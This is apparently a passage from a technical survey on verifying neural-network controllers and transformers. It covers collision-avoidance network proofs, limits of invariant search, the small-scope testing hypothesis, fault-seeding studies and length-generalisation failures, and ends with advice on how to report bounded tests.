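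These networks advise pilots to climb or descend. Each has 270 ReLUs, in six hidden layers of 45, and chooses among nine advisories. The envelope came from earlier work on the same collision avoidance system. The analysis covers intruders in level flight, at relative heights of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, but excludes cases where the advisory is "clear of conflict". The results depend on the previous advisory.

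| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 h |
| Descend, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
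| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one counterexample, the network advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. Six seconds later, the aircraft nearly collide. The two proofs of safety do not extend to intruders that are climbing or descending, because a partial search found counterexamples for both in that case.

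### When no invariant turns up

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states it can reach. Alavi and colleagues state the equivalent fact for barrier functions, that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier function. But that function can take any form, while a tool has to search among sets it can represent and check, such as boxes or sets defined by polynomials or by networks of a certain size.

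For any form of invariant that an algorithm can list and check, such as a finite union of polytopes with rational corners, some safe ReLU loop has no invariant of that form. Otherwise, we could decide whether a loop ever reaches a bad state by simulating the run from a given starting state and, in parallel, checking candidate invariants one after another. If the loop were unsafe, the simulation would reach a bad state, and if it were safe, some candidate would pass. But this problem is undecidable even for a single starting state. It follows that no algorithm can find a checkable invariant for every safe loop.

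When a search keeps failing, it is unclear whether the system is unsafe, the form is too simple, or the next attempt would succeed. Wooding and colleagues note that their cycle of training and checking can continue until someone stops it. The method in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the same limitation, but it can combine several invariants when one is not enough. For an oscillator, the first invariant did not cover the starting state (2.249, 2), so the method built a second simple controller with its own invariant. The two invariants together covered every starting state.

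### Dependence on the assumed plant

An invariant proves safety only for the plant in the model, so a valid proof does not rule out failure on a real plant that behaves differently. In the example with x → 0.7x, the plant is x + u and the controller picks u = −0.3x. If the real plant is 1.4x + u, the same controller makes the loop multiply x by 1.1, and a run that starts at 1 leaves the interval [−1, 1] in the first step.

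A proof can allow for some error in the model. The interval [−1, 1] remains invariant if the plant's factor is anywhere from −0.7 to 1.3, or if the factor is 1 and a disturbance shifts the state by at most 0.3 in either direction at each step. Someone still has to show that the real plant stays within these limits. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* addresses changes after deployment by repairing an existing barrier function instead of training a new one.

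The problem remains when the model is learned from data. Wooding and colleagues reconstruct the plant from a single recorded run, which has seven steps in their main example. The reconstruction is exact if the recording has no noise and a list of terms chosen in advance includes every term in the plant's equations. If the list is missing a term, the solver can accept a barrier function that the real plant violates.

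## Testing up to a chosen size without a proof that it suffices

When a system has no usable size bound and no one has found an invariant, a tester can still pick a size and test up to it. The usual justification is the small-scope hypothesis, that most bugs show up in some small case. The evidence for this hypothesis is good for ordinary software. It fits neural networks less well, because a network trained on short inputs is often right on short inputs but wrong on longer ones.

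### Running all small tests

Daniel Jackson's tool Alloy analyses software designs written in a logic so expressive that no algorithm can check every design. The designer therefore picks a scope, which limits the number of objects of each kind, and Alloy looks for a counterexample within it. With a scope of five, a network design has at most five nodes, five packets and so on. The article *Alloy* calls this search "running all small tests". Even at this scope, a relation among five nodes can take 2²⁵ values, so a design with five such relations has about 4 × 10³⁷ states. Alloy uses a SAT solver, which can cover them all without listing them.

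The small scope hypothesis is an empirical claim about where bugs occur, not a theorem. In many case studies, Alloy users repeated an analysis at several scopes and found that a small scope would have exposed every bug they discovered. This comparison leaves out any bug that appears only at scopes larger than those they tried.

For some designs, a sufficient test size can be calculated. In *A Simple Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, Momtahan does this for types of object that a system only reads, outputs, copies and tests for equality. If no counterexample exists with up to that many objects of the type, adding more will not produce one. No such calculation works in general. In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) prove that, for programs made of logical rules, no algorithm can decide whether passing every test of a given size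 guarantees correctness, even if the rules contain no negation.

### Planting faults and counting how many turn up

In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003), Marinov, Andoni and colleagues measured how many faults small tests catch. They took ten data structures, such as search trees and heaps, and made between 205 and 297 altered copies of each, for example by swapping one variable for another. They then ran every copy on all valid inputs up to a size limit and compared the results with the original's.

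With limits of five or seven, the tests caught between 89% and 99.6% of the copies. Some of the rest behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them. For search trees with up to seven nodes, generating and checking all 41,300 inputs took about ten seconds.

One of the planted faults is in a loop that walks down a search tree. In the original, each pass moves one node further down, but in the faulty copy every pass goes back to the same node. In trees with up to four nodes, the loop runs at most once, so the two versions behave the same, even though testing on these trees executes every line of the code. With five nodes, the loop can run twice, and the faulty copy then never stops.

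Marinov and colleagues also compared testing all inputs up to one size with testing the same number of random inputs from the next size up. The random inputs did worse on five structures, but by no more than about one percentage point. They did better on two, by about five and two points, and in both cases the smaller size was only four. Testing all inputs up to the smaller size was therefore better only when that size was already large enough.

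Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with rule-based programs for puzzles and graph problems. They measured an input's size by the number of different constants in it.

| Problem | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 22% at size 2, 43% at size 3, 95% at size 4 |
| Solitaire | 0% at size 2, 4% at size 4, 96% at size 6 |
| Knight's tour | 0% at size 5, 77% at size 6, 78% at size 7 |
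| Labyrinth | 6% at size 6, 7% at size 7, 94% at size 8 |

Oetsch and colleagues treat a catching rate that has stopped rising as a hint that the remaining copies are equivalent to the original, and they inspected a sample to confirm this. The inspection matters because the rate can level off and then rise again. For Labyrinth, it barely changed from size 6 to size 7, but tests of size 8 caught nearly all the copies.

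### Three machines are usually enough

Planted faults may differ from real ones. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data on many machines. Most had occurred on large clusters, but 37% could be reproduced on one machine, 84% on at most two, and 98% on at most three.

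All but one of the failures needed fewer than ten machines, and the exception needed more than 1,024. In that case, the number of simultaneous connections to Redis, a data store, exceeded an operating system limit, Redis mishandled the resulting error, and the whole cluster hung.

Even with few machines, the search can still be large because it must cover sequences of events. About 77% of the failures needed more than one event, such as a write followed by a restart, and in 88% of those the order mattered. Still, 90% of all the failures needed no more than three events. The sample contains only failures that users noticed and developers confirmed, so it would miss an undiagnosed fault that appears only on a thousand machines. The diameters of 1 to 8 for fault-tolerant algorithms are similarly small, but in those cases a solver proved that longer runs reach no new states.

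### Why small cases represent large ones

The hypothesis assumes that a program treats large cases by the same rules as small ones. For example, a loop runs the same code on the thousandth item as on the third. The hypothesis also assumes that most faults involve only a few interacting parts. If so, a tester can delete everything else from a failing case, and the smaller case will still fail.

The Redis failure violates the first premise, because the system's behaviour changes at a fixed number of connections. Programmers can often find such limits and work around them in a test. For example, the database HBase splits a table only after it grows past a threshold, but Yuan and colleagues point out that testers can force the split to happen early. A neural network may also start to behave differently at some length, but its weights contain no labelled threshold that a tester could lower.

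### Networks that learn from short inputs

Research on length generalisation studies whether networks treat long inputs like short ones. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained language models to add. Models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, all had zero accuracy at 20 digits. When trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, the largest model reached 98.8% accuracy at 60 digits, while the 770-million-parameter model reached 44%.

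Tests at the training lengths would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy at those lengths always reached 100% during training, but accuracy on longer numbers eventually began to fall. More data did not help. A model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right, whether it had 100,000 training examples or 10 million.

Later work did better by changing the training setup. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers with relative position encodings, trained on five-digit addition, could add longer numbers in tests of up to 20 digits. For multiplication by a three-digit number, mixing 50 long examples into a training set of 5,000 was enough to extend the other number from five digits to 35. A tester who sees only short inputs has no obvious way to tell which of these networks were trained on the long examples.

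Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared many tasks under the same conditions. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. They tried three model sizes and nine position encodings, with five training runs for each combination, and counted a task as solved if any single network passed at every size. In a separate experiment, they trained a fixed architecture at each size up to 256 and tested it at that same size.

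| Task | Trained on sizes 8 to 32, tested to 256 | Trained and tested at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Are all symbols 1? Is any symbol 1? | Solved | Solved |
| Majority | Solved | Solved |
| One lookup by content | Solved | Solved |
| Balanced brackets, limited depth | Failed | Solved |
| Balanced brackets, one type, unlimited depth | Solved | Failed |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | Failed | Failed |
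| Binary addition | Failed | Failed |
| Two or three chained lookups | Failed | Failed |
| Is there a path between two nodes of a graph? | Failed | Failed |

The failure on brackets of limited depth is the most relevant to small-scope testing, because a transformer could learn this task at the larger sizes, but none of the networks trained only on short inputs passed. Parity is less of a worry for a tester, because the networks could not fit even their training data, so short tests would expose the problem. The experiment with short training inputs had more architectures to choose from, which may explain why the result for brackets of unlimited depth looks backwards. The best position encoding differs from task to task.

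A task counted as solved may still have counterexamples, because the pass mark was 90% on a scale where guessing scores 0%. A network that answers yes-or-no questions could pass with one wrong answer in 20.

*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles testing up to a chosen size. The researchers trained very small transformers on inputs of up to 51 symbols, chose which version of each network to keep without looking at longer inputs, and then tested the networks on inputs of up to 511 symbols. The networks still reported the first symbol accurately and kept much of their accuracy on the majority task. They had also learned to look up the symbol at a given position in inputs of up to 51 symbols, but on longer inputs their accuracy at this task fell much closer to chance.

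The first premise therefore holds for some tasks and fails for others, and good results on short inputs do not show whether it holds for a given task. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that transformers do not seem to generalise to longer inputs on most tasks. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), generalising reliably to much longer inputs remains hard, even with careful tuning.

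Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models on 17 of these tasks, at sizes up to 128. At size 128, the only two tasks that any model solved were checking whether all or any symbols are 1 and checking whether a graph contains a given edge. No model could reliably look up an item by its position in a list of 128. The models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, which limits what they can compute, so the results do not carry over directly to models that reason before they answer.

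### Faults that do not shrink

The second premise is that a failing case stays a failure when we delete most of it. This premise does not hold for one of the errors that Nogueira and colleagues found. Their models wrote each digit of a sum with a label for its place. A model trained on 30-digit numbers began a 60-digit answer with 23 correct labels, from 60 down to 38. It then jumped to 27, leaving out ten digits, and continued correctly to the end. Such skipping occurred across model sizes and amounts of training data. It seems to depend on the length of the answer, not on a few particular digits, so shortening the sum to a length the model has learned removes the fault.

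Rounding in attention can have a similar effect. When a head weights all positions equally, each weight rounds to zero once the input is long enough, and the failure can't be traced to a small set of symbols. The short counterexamples that Khmelnitsky and colleagues found in recurrent networks look more like faults in ordinary programs.

A controller or software agent can fail late in a run for two different reasons. One is chance. If each step has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failure, a 20-step test has a 2% chance of including a failure, while a 2,000-step run has an 86% chance. The longer run only gives the failure more chances to occur, and a single step from the right state would reproduce it. Yuan and colleagues similarly argue that large clusters fail more often because they are exposed to more varied workloads and faults, even though three machines are enough to reproduce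 nearly all the failures.

The other cause is something that builds up during the run. A short test may still be enough if it starts late. For the pendulum controller that first failed at step 51, a tester could start from the state at step 50, which is only two numbers. But if a language model's context contains the whole history of its run, starting at step 2,000 requires a very long input.

One remedy is to keep each part of the run short. In the 2026 work on low-precision transformers, the model reasons in segments and passes a summary from one to the next. On Sudoku puzzles, the segments stayed about as long as in training, while the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as much simpler than length generalisation. Testing single segments then resembles testing single steps of a controller, but the tests still need to include the kinds of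 summary that long runs produce.

### The case for testing anyway

Small tests find real faults with little effort. Yuan and colleagues found that a unit test, which exercises one part of a program, could reproduce 77% of the failures they studied. Simple tests of error-handling code could have detected the underlying fault in 58% of the failures that affected all or most users.

The worst cases in theory may also be unlike anything training produces. The proof that counting transformers have no computable bound on counterexample length uses networks built by hand to encode equations. Altabaa and colleagues note that training may never find such solutions, even when they exist. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves that certain transformers with one or two layers generalise to longer inputs when short inputs can simulate their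 internal behaviour on long ones. This is a precise version of the first premise, and some trained networks may satisfy it.

This is a good reason to expect counterexamples far shorter than the worst-case bounds, but a weaker reason to expect them within the size a tester chooses. The 20-digit sums and 256-symbol inputs that caused failures are tiny compared with the theoretical bounds, but tests at the training lengths would have missed those failures. Some tests should therefore be as long as the inputs the system will receive in use. Henry and colleagues reach the related conclusion that training fixed-precision transformers on longer examples can be exponentially more efficient than training them on more examples.

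### Reporting a bounded test

If a test finds no failure, testers can report that the stated search method found no violation up to the stated size. The search method matters as much as the size. Nogueira and colleagues trained a model on numbers drawn at random from all those with up to 60 digits. It scored 100% on test questions drawn the same way, but 1.4% on questions that covered all lengths from 2 to 60 digits equally.

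Both tests used numbers of "up to 60 digits". But about 90% of the numbers below 10⁶⁰ have exactly 60 digits, and a random draw has fewer than 50 digits only once in 100 billion times. The first test therefore gave almost no evidence about shorter numbers.

An exhaustive test supports a stronger statement than a random one. If a program handles all 41,300 valid inputs with up to seven nodes correctly, the test proves that the program is correct for those inputs. There are 10¹²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 60 digits, so a test of 10,000 random pairs is a sample. If it finds no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03% for pairs drawn in the same way. This still allows a huge number of counterexamples, and the bound does not apply if an attacker chooses the inputs.

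A report should also state every size limit used in the test. A cluster test with three machines may still need a large table, and an agent test has limits on the number of steps, the context length and the number of runs. An accurate result for the agent might read, "The agent took no forbidden action in 500 runs of at most 200 steps and 50,000 tokens each, on tasks drawn at random from the stated list."
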